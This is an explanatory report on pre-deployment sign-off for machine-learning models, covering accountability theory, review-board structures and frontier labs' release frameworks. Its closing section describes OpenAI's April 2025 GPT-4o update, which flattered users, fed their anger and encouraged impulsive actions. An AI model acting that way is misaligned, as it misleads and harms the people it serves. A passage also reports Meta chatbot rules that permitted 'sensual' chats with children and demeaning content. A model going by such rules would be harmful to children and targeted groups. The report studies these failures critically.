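# Pre-deployment sign-off for machine-learning models: do approvals and documentation add accountability?

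## What a sign-off is and what it is meant to add

Pre-deployment sign-off is the step at which named people in an organisation approve a machine-learning model before it goes into use. The record usually includes a description of the model, test results, a completed checklist and one or more signatures. Banks, hospitals, technology companies and AI developers run some version of it, under names such as model approval, launch review or go/no-go decision. Its supporters expect it to stop bad releases and to make somebody answerable for the models that are released, but whether it does either needs to be tested against evidence.

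### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a lender wants to stop assessing personal-loan applications by hand. Its data scientists use five years of past loans to train a model, which is a statistical procedure that estimates an applicant's chance of defaulting within a year from facts such as income, debts and repayment history. The lender then sets a cut-off of 5% and automatically approves anyone whose estimated chance is below it.

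Bank supervisors use the word "model" in nearly this sense. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), three US agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates from data. That definition covers the default estimator but not a spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's debts. The agencies left generative AI out of the guidance because they considered it too new and fast-changing, but in ordinary usage the systems behind chatbots are models too.

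A model is deployed when its outputs start to affect real people or decisions. For the lender, that is the day the first applicant gets an answer from the model. Laws sometimes define deployment differently. California's SB 53 (2025), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, counts a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) as deployed when its developer makes it available to a third party. In-house use does not count, so under a similar test the lender's credit model would never be deployed. SB 53 does, however, require the largest developers to explain how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company.

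The lender sets up a release gate between training and deployment: the model cannot be deployed until it meets stated conditions or someone approves an exception. The conditions might be a minimum accuracy on loans the model has not seen, a finished legal review and a written account of the model's limits. An exception could, for example, let the launch go ahead even though the legal review will be two weeks late.

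A sign-off is a recorded statement by a named person or body that the model may be released, or that one aspect of it is acceptable. A lawyer who signs that the lender may use the data is vouching only for that aspect. The head of consumer lending, who signs the release, holds the decision right, which is the authority to approve, refuse or override, as distinct from the right to be consulted. The lender's rules could also give the lawyer a veto, or only a hearing, and the signature on the form would look the same in both cases.

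The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes an initial go/no-go decision in its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation should know enough to make this decision once it has studied a system's context and likely impacts, and its executives should take responsibility for decisions about risk. *Manage*, a companion page of suggested actions, describes the decision as a formal weighing of a system's risks against its benefits. Approval is a small part of the whole process, though. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) sets out a long list of governance tasks, developed with companies and tried out at a large Finnish financial firm. "Algorithm approval" is task 27, after verification and validation, and by then most of the work that makes a model good or bad is done.

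### What each department vouches for

At the lender, four groups of staff sign.

Engineers vouch that the model's predicted defaults match actual ones, within an agreed margin, on past loans kept out of training, and that the live software calculates the model's inputs the same way the training code did. Product staff vouch that the cut-off yields a volume of loans the lender can fund and that call-centre staff know what to tell someone the model turns down. Lawyers vouch that the lender may use these data for this purpose and that its refusal letters and treatment of protected groups comply with the law. Ethics staff, whom some companies call a responsible-AI team, vouch that somebody has checked whether the model's errors affect some groups more than others, for instance whether it wrongly refuses young applicants more often than older ones, and that any gap is tolerable.

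All four statements can be true and the release can still be a mistake, because nobody has vouched that the model, at its current cut-off, works for the people who are about to apply. The engineers tested it on past borrowers, whom the lender's staff had already accepted. Product staff plan to advertise the loans to students, most of whom have never borrowed. The ethics team measured error rates at a 5% cut-off, and a week later product staff changed it to 3%.

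Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, borrow a point from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that decisions may each be correct in the limited context in which someone made them and still combine into a failure. NIST likewise warns that people in charge of one part of an AI project often cannot fully see or control the others. Even an accurate model can do damage, and the bank supervisors' *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) lists wrong or inappropriate use as one of two main sources of model risk, alongside errors in the model. The lender's student campaign is a case of misuse, because product staff planned a use that the engineers had not tested. Collecting four signatures does not address this problem, so someone with the authority to decide has to vouch for the combination of tested model and planned use.

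### Why a signature is not yet accountability

The most widely used definition of accountability in this field comes from the study of government. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but researchers have since applied his definition to machine learning, for example in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

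Suppose the head of consumer lending signs the release form and an assistant files it on a shared drive. There is an actor who had a duty to sign, but it is nobody's job to read the form, nobody asks why the student campaign looked safe, and nothing happens to the signer if the judgement was careless. By Bovens's definition, the lender has produced information but not accountability. Bovens makes the same point about transparency, which gives a forum material to work with but does not ensure that any particular forum examines it. The same signature would come with accountability if a risk committee called the signer in six months later, asked about the students and could take away the signer's right to make such decisions.

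Some scholars consider reporting and debate enough for accountability. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, though not that they be imposed, and he defines them broadly to include fines, a damaged career, or a veto by which the forum blocks the decision. He treats accountability as something that mostly happens after the fact, but he also describes parliamentary committees that make ministers defend a position before they travel to Brussels and change it if the defence fails. A release board that can question developers and refuse a launch works in much the same way. The board then needs a forum of its own, because otherwise it answers to no one for its approvals.

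Raji and colleagues define accountability more loosely, as the state of being responsible or answerable for a system and its impacts. An organisation can mostly meet that definition by writing a name on a form. The stricter definition is more useful for judging a sign-off process because one can check who asks the questions, when they last asked any, and what they could do about a bad answer.

Some evidence suggests that records are far more common than outside questions about them. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. In 87% of cases, the respondent's organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Only 11% reported that an outside organisation had ever queried or challenged the records. The respondents came from an online panel and most had five years' experience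 or less, so some may not have known of such challenges. The 11% figure also excludes questions from colleagues.

*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public to Bovens's actor and forum, arguing that people need a way to have harms recognised and to seek redress. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* goes further and treats blameworthy harm as almost always enough to give the victim a place in the forum. A student whom the lender wrongly refuses has the strongest reason to question the release, but would normally never learn that a sign-off file exists.

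### Three effects a sign-off may have

A sign-off may lead the lender to delay, narrow or drop a launch. It may also establish who is responsible and preserve evidence of what people knew when they decided. Raji and colleagues expect all three effects from internal audits before launch. In their account, an audit can inform a decision to abandon a system, records who took part and how, and leaves a trail of documents. They argue from the experience of aerospace, medicine and finance and illustrate the method with an invented company, but they did not measure the effects.

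An organisation can get some of these effects without the others. If the lender's executives settled on a launch date months ago, the sign-off doesn't change the release, but it still names someone and dates the test results. If an engineer talks a product manager out of the student campaign over lunch, the conversation changes the decision without leaving a record.

Responsibility is hard to assign because of what Bovens calls the "problem of many hands": so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A signature helps because it gives them a first person to ask. But Bovens also argues that fair blame depends on what each person contributed rather than their formal position, and a signature mostly proves position. If the engineers gave the head of consumer lending a misleading test report, the person named on the form is the wrong one to blame.

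A record's value as evidence depends heavily on when it was written. Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency* that a record written after a decision may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation. A statement that the decider makes on the day of the decision does not have that weakness, provided it is true.

### How a gate stops a faulty model

A sign-off prevents a faulty release only if someone notices the fault, the warning reaches the person who decides, and that person holds the release. At the lender, a reviewer notices that the test data contain almost no students. The reviewer's note either reaches the head of consumer lending or stays unread on page 31 of an appendix. If the head reads it, they either postpone the campaign or decide that the risk is worth taking.

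Put illustrative numbers on the steps. Say reviewers notice 60% of faults, half of the resulting warnings reach the decider, and the decider holds the release in 30% of those cases:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09

Of 100 faulty models submitted for sign-off, reviewers catch 60, and the decider hears about 30 of those and holds 9. These illustrative figures show how quickly a series of partly effective steps loses its effect, and where an improvement would help most. If reviewers caught every fault and nothing else changed, the decider would hold 15 models. If reviewers still missed 40% of faults but the decider acted on every warning received, 30 would be held. For this lender, better test reports would help less than a decider more willing to hold models.

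The calculation is simplified. Each later figure applies only to the cases that got through the step before. The steps also affect each other over time, since reviewers whose last three warnings management ignored may well check the fourth model less carefully. The product doesn't measure how many sound models the gate delays by mistake, or how many of the nine someone would have stopped without it.

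### Why the file cannot settle the matter

That last number matters most for judging a gate, and the lender's records do not contain it. Suppose the file shows forty approvals in three years and no refusals. The reviewers may have approved whatever they were given, or the developers may have fixed every serious fault beforehand because they knew a strict reviewer was waiting. The second explanation is reasonable, since Bovens notes that actors often anticipate a forum's bad opinion and adjust in advance. Refusals are ambiguous too, because the team might have withdrawn the same models on its own. Telling these cases apart requires comparing similar teams with and without a gate, or the same team before and after it gets one. At a minimum, one needs a refusal where other evidence shows that management had meant to go ahead.

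The records may also be wrong. Brandes planted 164 defects, one at a time, in three invented decision records and ran an automatic format check on them. The check caught every deleted required field but no other kind of defect, and it accepted a record whose rule, scope and limits were all blank. Any check of this kind would also accept a complete record whose contents were false.

In a survey of people who keep records, by Chappidi and colleagues, 58% said that record-keeping had produced changes in their organisation, and 50 of those 58 respondents called the changes positive. Only 22% said that employees had changed their behaviour, and 23% reported attempts to resist or evade the record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues who altered data in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. These are self-reports about record-keeping in general, with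 no comparison group, so they cannot show what a release gate adds.

### Where the practice comes from

The parts of today's sign-off process developed separately. US bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk in April 2011, which extended their 2000 advice on validation. They replaced that guidance in April 2026. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, posted in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues proposed the model card, a short standard document to help people judge whether a model suits a given use. In January 2020, Raji and colleagues introduced a framework for companies to audit their algorithms internally before launch. From 2023, the leading AI labs published their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. California's legislature acknowledged those voluntary frameworks in SB 53 but found some developers' reporting inconsistent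 and insufficient. Since January 2026, the state has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

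## How approval is divided among engineering, product, legal and ethics staff

People who build AI products often disagree about which of them can stop a release. Engineers, designers and company ethicists tend to point to the product manager, who sets a product's priorities and gets it ready to ship, but product managers often point to someone else. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States about generative AI and surveyed 303 people in product jobs, most of them in the US, the UK or Canada. The interviewees tended to see themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards from above, not as gatekeepers who exercise their own judgement. One of them, called Peter in the paper, said that a launch involved so many teams and so much bureaucracy that "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". If engineers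 believe that the product manager decides, and the product manager believes that a superior does, everyone can sign off on a model without anyone having decided to release it.

Product managers also lose out by refusing, because companies reward them for shipping. In the survey, 77% of respondents said that they or their team lacked clarity about what responsible use looked like. A quarter had audited a generative AI tool, and 14% had attacked one to find its failures. The odds of reporting such attacks were about 14 times as high at companies with a policy on generative AI as at companies without one. The policy may have led to the testing, or careful companies may do both. The survey is weaker evidence about release decisions than the interviews, because fewer than half of the respondents called themselves product managers and people could qualify just by using generative AI at work. Google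 funded the research.

Other studies report the same gap between formal roles and actual power. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. They found that oversight boards, mandatory checklists and risk thresholds before deployment are becoming more common, but more than 120 of the studies also included reports that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments, so almost everything known about the arrangements below comes from what employees told researchers. These accounts are useful for finding where warnings get lost, but they don't reliably measure how often an approval step stops a bad model.

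### Reviewers in sequence

In the simplest arrangement, reviewers examine the file one after another. At the lender, the engineers would finish testing the credit model, and the file would then go to privacy, security, legal and ethics reviewers in that order, and finally to the head of consumer lending. Each reviewer approves one aspect or sends the file back.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, give the most detailed account of such a procedure in technology companies. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight companies. Where the practice was well established, a product had to pass several checkpoints, each with a specific person in charge of approval. Product teams submitted risk assessments, fairness measurements and benchmark comparisons. Some interviewees said that senior leaders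 read these closely and asked whether the team had cherry-picked its data. Ethics staff could require essential changes before release and schedule changes that would take longer for later versions. Because product teams knew the review was coming, they also had to consider possible harms earlier.

Every reviewer can formally refuse approval, but the interviewees said a lawyer's objection carried much more weight than an ethics objection, provided the lawyer could point to a regulation. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who did so would override any amount of disagreement among executives. Product teams usually made the final decision on ethics objections. At a company with well-defined release procedures, a scientist on an ethics team who was brought in three months before a major launch recalled the message as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Another interviewee,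 who worked on fairness, saw virtually no way to get a fix made if it hurt the product and there was no legal risk in the near or medium term.

Ethics and product teams sometimes negotiate. One ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team kept the feature because it considered it a selling point, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the system.

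Problems tended to go unfixed after ethics staff had measured them. Ethics staff had much more control over finding problems than over fixing them, and many admitted that they knew little about how product teams weighed their findings. At more than one company, people who worked on generative AI said that colleagues had known before launch about problems that later made the news, but nobody had prioritized fixing them. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed only ethics staff, and product managers might have described some of the same objections as vague or late. Several interviewees conceded that the product team should make the trade-off.

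### A committee

In a committee review, the developers submit their documents, members read them (often separately), and the group meets to approve the model, refuse it or send it back with conditions. At the meeting, an engineer and a lawyer can notice that their approvals rest on different assumptions, which signatures on a form would not reveal.

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. The interviews took place between July and September 2023. Eight of the 17 described a review board at their organisation, and the boards differed most in their power to decide:

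| Sector | What the board reviews | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Models according to risk | No decision power |
| Technology | Documentation | No decision power |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Everything | Co-chairs decide |
| Health | What developers submit during development | No decision power |
| Finance | Everything, in proportion to risk | Consensus |
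| Finance | Everything, in proportion to risk | Consensus |

Five boards could stop a model and three could only advise. The five differed in who could refuse a release. Under a unanimous vote, any member can block it. Under a majority vote, a clinician who alone sees a danger to patients can be outvoted by colleagues who know less about it. Where the co-chairs decide, the other members are in effect advisers.

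The interviewees did not say who could overrule a board, though this matters as much as the voting rule. A board's refusal is much weaker if a chief executive can reverse it by email than if reversing it requires a written exception with reasons.

Committees also miss concerns because of scheduling and workload. Most of the boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee found it hard to get timely contributions from people who put their main jobs first. At one finance company, low-risk approvals could be nearly instant, but complex ones took two weeks to a month. A full review at one health organisation could take more than a year. Slow review gives developers a reason to avoid submitting a model to the committee, which was easy to do at the health board that reviewed models only when developers asked.

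Hadley and colleagues concluded that review boards were among the more effective forms of internal oversight, but the evidence for this is weak. Nearly every interviewee struggled to say what success would look like. Some organisations counted reviews or approvals, and one finance company measured success by the absence of public failures. One health board counted the problems it caught before deployment, which is closer to a useful measure. None had a threshold for how many reviews, approvals or caught problems would be enough.

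### One accountable owner with advisers

Some organisations let one person decide and make everybody else an adviser. At the lender, the engineers, lawyers and ethics staff would each send an opinion to the head of consumer lending, who could approve or refuse the model against all their advice. Only a superior could override the decision.

Four of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed worked at organisations with a single approver, often with a title like chief AI officer. Three of those organisations also had a review board. The interviewees liked the speed and the clear chain of command, but worried that one person would know too little, have too much to do or have a conflict of interest, and that the arrangement would stop working when that person left. These worries are reasonable, but a committee does not remove them all, since its members can also have conflicts of interest.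 It is also harder to ask eight people than one why they approved something.

When a single owner approves deployment, the main danger is that the summary they read leaves out reviewers' doubts. Microsoft's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on deploying a model. They receive the documentation of its capability assessments and a recommendation with the case for deployment, which must include why the remaining risk is acceptable and the benefits outweigh it. An executive with little time may read the recommendation and skip the documentation, and would then learn of an engineer's doubt only if whoever drafted the recommendation chose to include it. Attaching reviewers' objections in their own words would be one easy remedy.

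In a large group of companies, it may be unclear who is responsible for approval. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) used interviews, written answers and documents to assess a multinational with more than 50 business units. They do not name the company, though five of the nine authors work at the luxury group LVMH. A group-wide charter set out principles such as fairness and privacy, but the group was still developing ways to check compliance. Often there was no single route for escalating high-risk projects to senior staff, so an engineer who raised a concern with a local manager could have nowhere to take it next. The units also rarely shared lessons from earlier problems, so one unit might repeat another's mistake.

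### Full review only for high-risk models

Careful review takes time, so many organisations sort models by risk first. A tool that predicts how many staff a call centre needs might require only a short form, while the lender's credit model would go to a board. Whoever does the sorting has a lot of power, because if a product manager puts a dangerous model in the low-risk tier, the board never gets the chance to refuse it.

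The drug company AstraZeneca uses tiers of this kind. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, observed its AI governance for 12 months and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca classified a system as low, medium or high risk according to the harm it might do to people or the company and how far it made decisions without human judgement. An "AI resolution board" reviewed high-risk uses. But the company had trouble settling which systems the rules covered. One manager insisted that the team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with long-established statistical techniques. AstraZeneca responded with a list of examples, which showed that the rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to arms of a clinical trial but not a routine statistical test.

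Staff also meant different things by risk. Research and development staff who worked with patients and their data thought of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. Two teams could therefore apply the same three labels in good faith and still send similar systems to different levels of review. AstraZeneca had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the mismatch would have been hard to spot.

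Interviewees told Ahlawat and colleagues that at some companies, legal and policy staff rather than the product team flagged products as high risk, which triggered fuller review. This reduces the product team's conflict of interest, though lawyers may be quicker to flag a product that could bring a lawsuit than one that could cause harm without breaking the law.

In May 2025 NPR reported, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, that Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Human reviewers previously had to approve changes before they reached users. Under the new procedure, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision, with a list of requirements that the team itself confirms it has met. Meta said that it wanted faster decisions and would automate only low-risk ones, keeping people for novel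 or complex issues. However, NPR had seen internal documents in which Meta considered automating reviews of AI safety and of risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not judge them on privacy.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Business Insider reported that the company had told staff it needed fewer people because an automated process had replaced many manual reviews. The cuts confirm that Meta went ahead with automation, but not whether it now misses more risks. For routine changes, a consistent automatic rule may well be better than a tired reviewer. The questionnaire is the weak point, because a team will not report a risk it does not recognise.

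### A separate audit team

In 2020, Raji and colleagues proposed a different division of labour, in which one team builds the model and another team at the same company audits it in five stages before launch.

At the lender, the auditors would begin with scoping, where they establish what the credit model is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's principles apply. In the mapping stage, they find out who built each part, interview those people and start a list of ways the model could fail. They then collect documents, including a model card and a description of the training data, and check what is missing. Next, they test the model themselves and rank the failures they find by likelihood and severity. Finally, in what Raji and colleagues call reflection, they compare the results with the principles from the first stage and work with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks.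 The company can then decide whether to launch.

An internal audit would probably catch the lender's problem with students. The auditors would learn about the planned advertising campaign during scoping, and anyone with both the campaign plan and the test data would see that the data contained almost no students. The auditors are still employees, though, and the company has to decide whether they can put a launch on hold or only give advice in a report.

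Audits can also skip examining the model. AstraZeneca commissioned an outside firm to audit its AI governance in the last quarter of 2021. The auditors reviewed the company's structures and looked more closely at selected projects, which they relied on the business to identify. They asked open-ended questions and read documents, but ran no technical tests on any model. One participant remarked, "I don't see what this has to do with AI". The same participant did not know the answer to a question about one system's training data, and had tried unsuccessfully to get access to data that an external partner held.

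The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, roughly one person's working year. Mökander and Floridi found that the prospect of the audit made managers talk to their teams about the company's principles and pushed business areas to set up procedures. They did not try to measure whether it also affected the AI systems. AstraZeneca funded the doctoral studentship of one of the two researchers.

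### Many hands and the arithmetic of shared review

All of these arrangements spread responsibility over several people, which brings back the problem of many hands, in which blame is hard to assign afterwards. Sharing the work can also weaken the review itself, because each reviewer may check less carefully, believing that others are checking.

A simple calculation illustrates how much this could matter. The figures are invented. Suppose four reviewers examine a model independently and each has a 30% chance of catching a given fault. All four miss it with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24, so the chance that at least one catches it is:

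1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

Now suppose that each reviewer reads less carefully because three others will also sign, and catches only 10% of faults. Together they catch:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

Four relaxed reviewers would then catch only slightly more than the 30% that one careful reviewer would catch alone. Three would catch less, at 27%, even though the form would have more signatures.

Shared information can weaken review as much as shared responsibility does. If all four reviewers read the same two-page summary, and a fault is visible in it only 30% of the time, even very attentive reviewers may catch the fault only about 30% of the time, because they all miss it when the summary doesn't show it. Adding a fifth reader would achieve almost nothing, while giving one of the four the raw test results could help a lot.

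The calculation assumes that every reviewer could catch every fault, which is false when reviewers are specialists. A lawyer is unlikely to spot a coding error, and an engineer is unlikely to spot an unlawful refusal letter. For many faults, only one of the lender's four departments is effectively a reviewer, and for a fault that falls between their specialties there may be none.

Nobody seems to have measured these catch rates for machine-learning models, but the behaviour behind the relaxed case does occur, as with Peter, the product manager who trusted that colleagues had already approved. Smith and colleagues found this attitude mostly at larger, more specialised organisations, which are also the most likely to have many signatories. Reviewers would stay more independent if they recorded their opinions before seeing anyone else's. This takes little effort, but it does not help if they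 all work from the same summary.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The report, which Global News also published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, described more than 200 pages of rules for the company's AI assistant and for chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

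Under those rules, a chatbot could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics, so a bot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A bot could also produce a false story about a living person's health if it added that the story was untrue.

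Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the passages on children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the updated document.

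The four groups had approved a rulebook rather than a model. The Reuters report does not show that they signed off the release of any particular chatbot. But approving a rulebook can have wider effects than approving one model, because Meta's staff and contractors were meant to use these standards when they built and trained its generative AI products. A reviewer who checked a chatbot against the rules could see it flirt with a child and correctly record that it complied. More such reviewers would not have helped, since they would all have applied the same faulty standard.

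It is not publicly known who read which pages, or whether anyone objected. The approvers may have skimmed a very long document, each department assuming that another had checked the sections on children, as in the relaxed review in the arithmetic above. Or they may have read the passages and accepted them. The age limit suggests that at least the people who drafted the rules had thought about where to draw the line, so a simple slip seems unlikely. The list of approvers is equally consistent with both explanations. Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them.

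## Who decides on release at frontier AI labs, and what has stopped one

The public learned who had approved Meta's chatbot rules only because Reuters reported on an internal document. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are more open about one part of their approval process. They publish rules for models that might contribute to a catastrophe. Under the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final decision and safety reviewers advise them. Actual releases show more clearly than the rules how much that advice counts, and OpenAI has described two of its own in some detail. It launched an update to GPT-4o despite testers' doubts, and it slowed down the release of GPT-6 Astra.

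### Advice and decision at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test whether a new model has dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research. The company is looking for risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping people with only basic technical training create a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it introduces an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development, even if it never plans a release.

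At OpenAI, staff write up the test results in a Capabilities Report and the protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to deploy the model and accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could also delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved.

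This is the arrangement with one accountable owner and several advisers, and the advisers are in a fairly weak position. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI stated explicitly so that the group could not "filibuster" a decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can. Members may still be willing to object, but one who opposed several launches in a row would depend on leadership for another term.

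The board committee is closer to a forum in Bovens's sense, since it can ask questions and the board can reverse the decision. However, OpenAI does not promise that the committee will examine every release beforehand. If the committee learns of a problem a month after launch, it can still make the company withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot undo what people did with the model in the meantime.

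OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each area and its reasons for deploying a major model, though it may redact or summarise them. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation on capability levels. Their scrutiny may matter more than the public's because they know what the summary leaves out. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act.

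All of these people depend on whoever writes the two reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times story that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. The framework makes leadership responsible for providing resources but sets no minimum number of testers, so it would not settle the matter.

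### Periodic risk reports at Anthropic

Anthropic's main approval document is a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a new report every three to six months. That version took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

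Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in its methods and evidence. The draft and the colleagues' comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and what to do about development and deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

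Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, so it can release a model between two of them. It must then publish a separate analysis if it judges the model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The officer must also approve "relevant" deployment decisions. Anthropic itself decides what counts as significant or relevant. A series of slightly better models might never trigger a separate analysis, although the next Risk Report would have to cover them all.

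The trust normally has no vote. It and the board each get one when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. Requiring extra approval makes sense because, in a race between several labs, each could use this argument to justify almost any release. The rule would be stronger if someone other than the executives determined when it applied.

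The trust can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Otherwise, outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The executives have already approved the report by then, so the review is more likely to embarrass the company or affect its next decision than to change this one. Anthropic says it is trying to get reviews finished earlier and may later require this.

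Anthropic also shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. Until July, it had promised them to all staff with ordinary clearance, who now get a minimally redacted version. The company said it made the change because it had grown and some of the material was sensitive.

### Google DeepMind and how the three compare

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company revised in February and September 2025, uses "critical capability levels" much as OpenAI uses its thresholds. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. General release must wait until the appropriate corporate governance body accepts the argument. The February version listed two councils at Google DeepMind and one at its parent company, Google, as examples of such bodies. In September the company extended these reviews to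 large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

A council that can reject a safety case has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. But outsiders cannot tell which council will decide on a given model, how it votes, or whether Google's chief executive can overrule it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts, with comments from colleagues | Staff who write the safety case |
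| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate" governance body |
| Who can overrule or block | Board | Board and trust, if the case leans on rivals' risks | Not specified |
| What the company publishes | Test results and reasons for major releases, with redactions | Risk Reports every three to six months, with redactions, and system cards | Model cards, and separate safety reports for some models |

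The table understates the power of Anthropic's board, because a board can normally overrule executives whether or not a safety policy mentions this power. The table also covers only what companies have promised to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, also assesses commitments, scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, some of them about governance. Checking whether a company keeps a commitment when a product is ready to ship requires looking at launches.

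### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it gave users the answers they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update passed review.

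The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The lender's credit model had likewise failed even though each of its parts looked sound.

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In-house experts spend time talking to each new model, which staff call "vibe checks", but some of them said that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned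 about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI then considered withholding the update based on these impressions alone, but launched it because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

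The testers sensed a problem but couldn't identify it, so their warning was weak. The people deciding on the launch weighed the warning and launched anyway. The gate failed at this decision. They had no rule for cases where experienced testers were uneasy but the numbers were fine, so they relied on the numbers.

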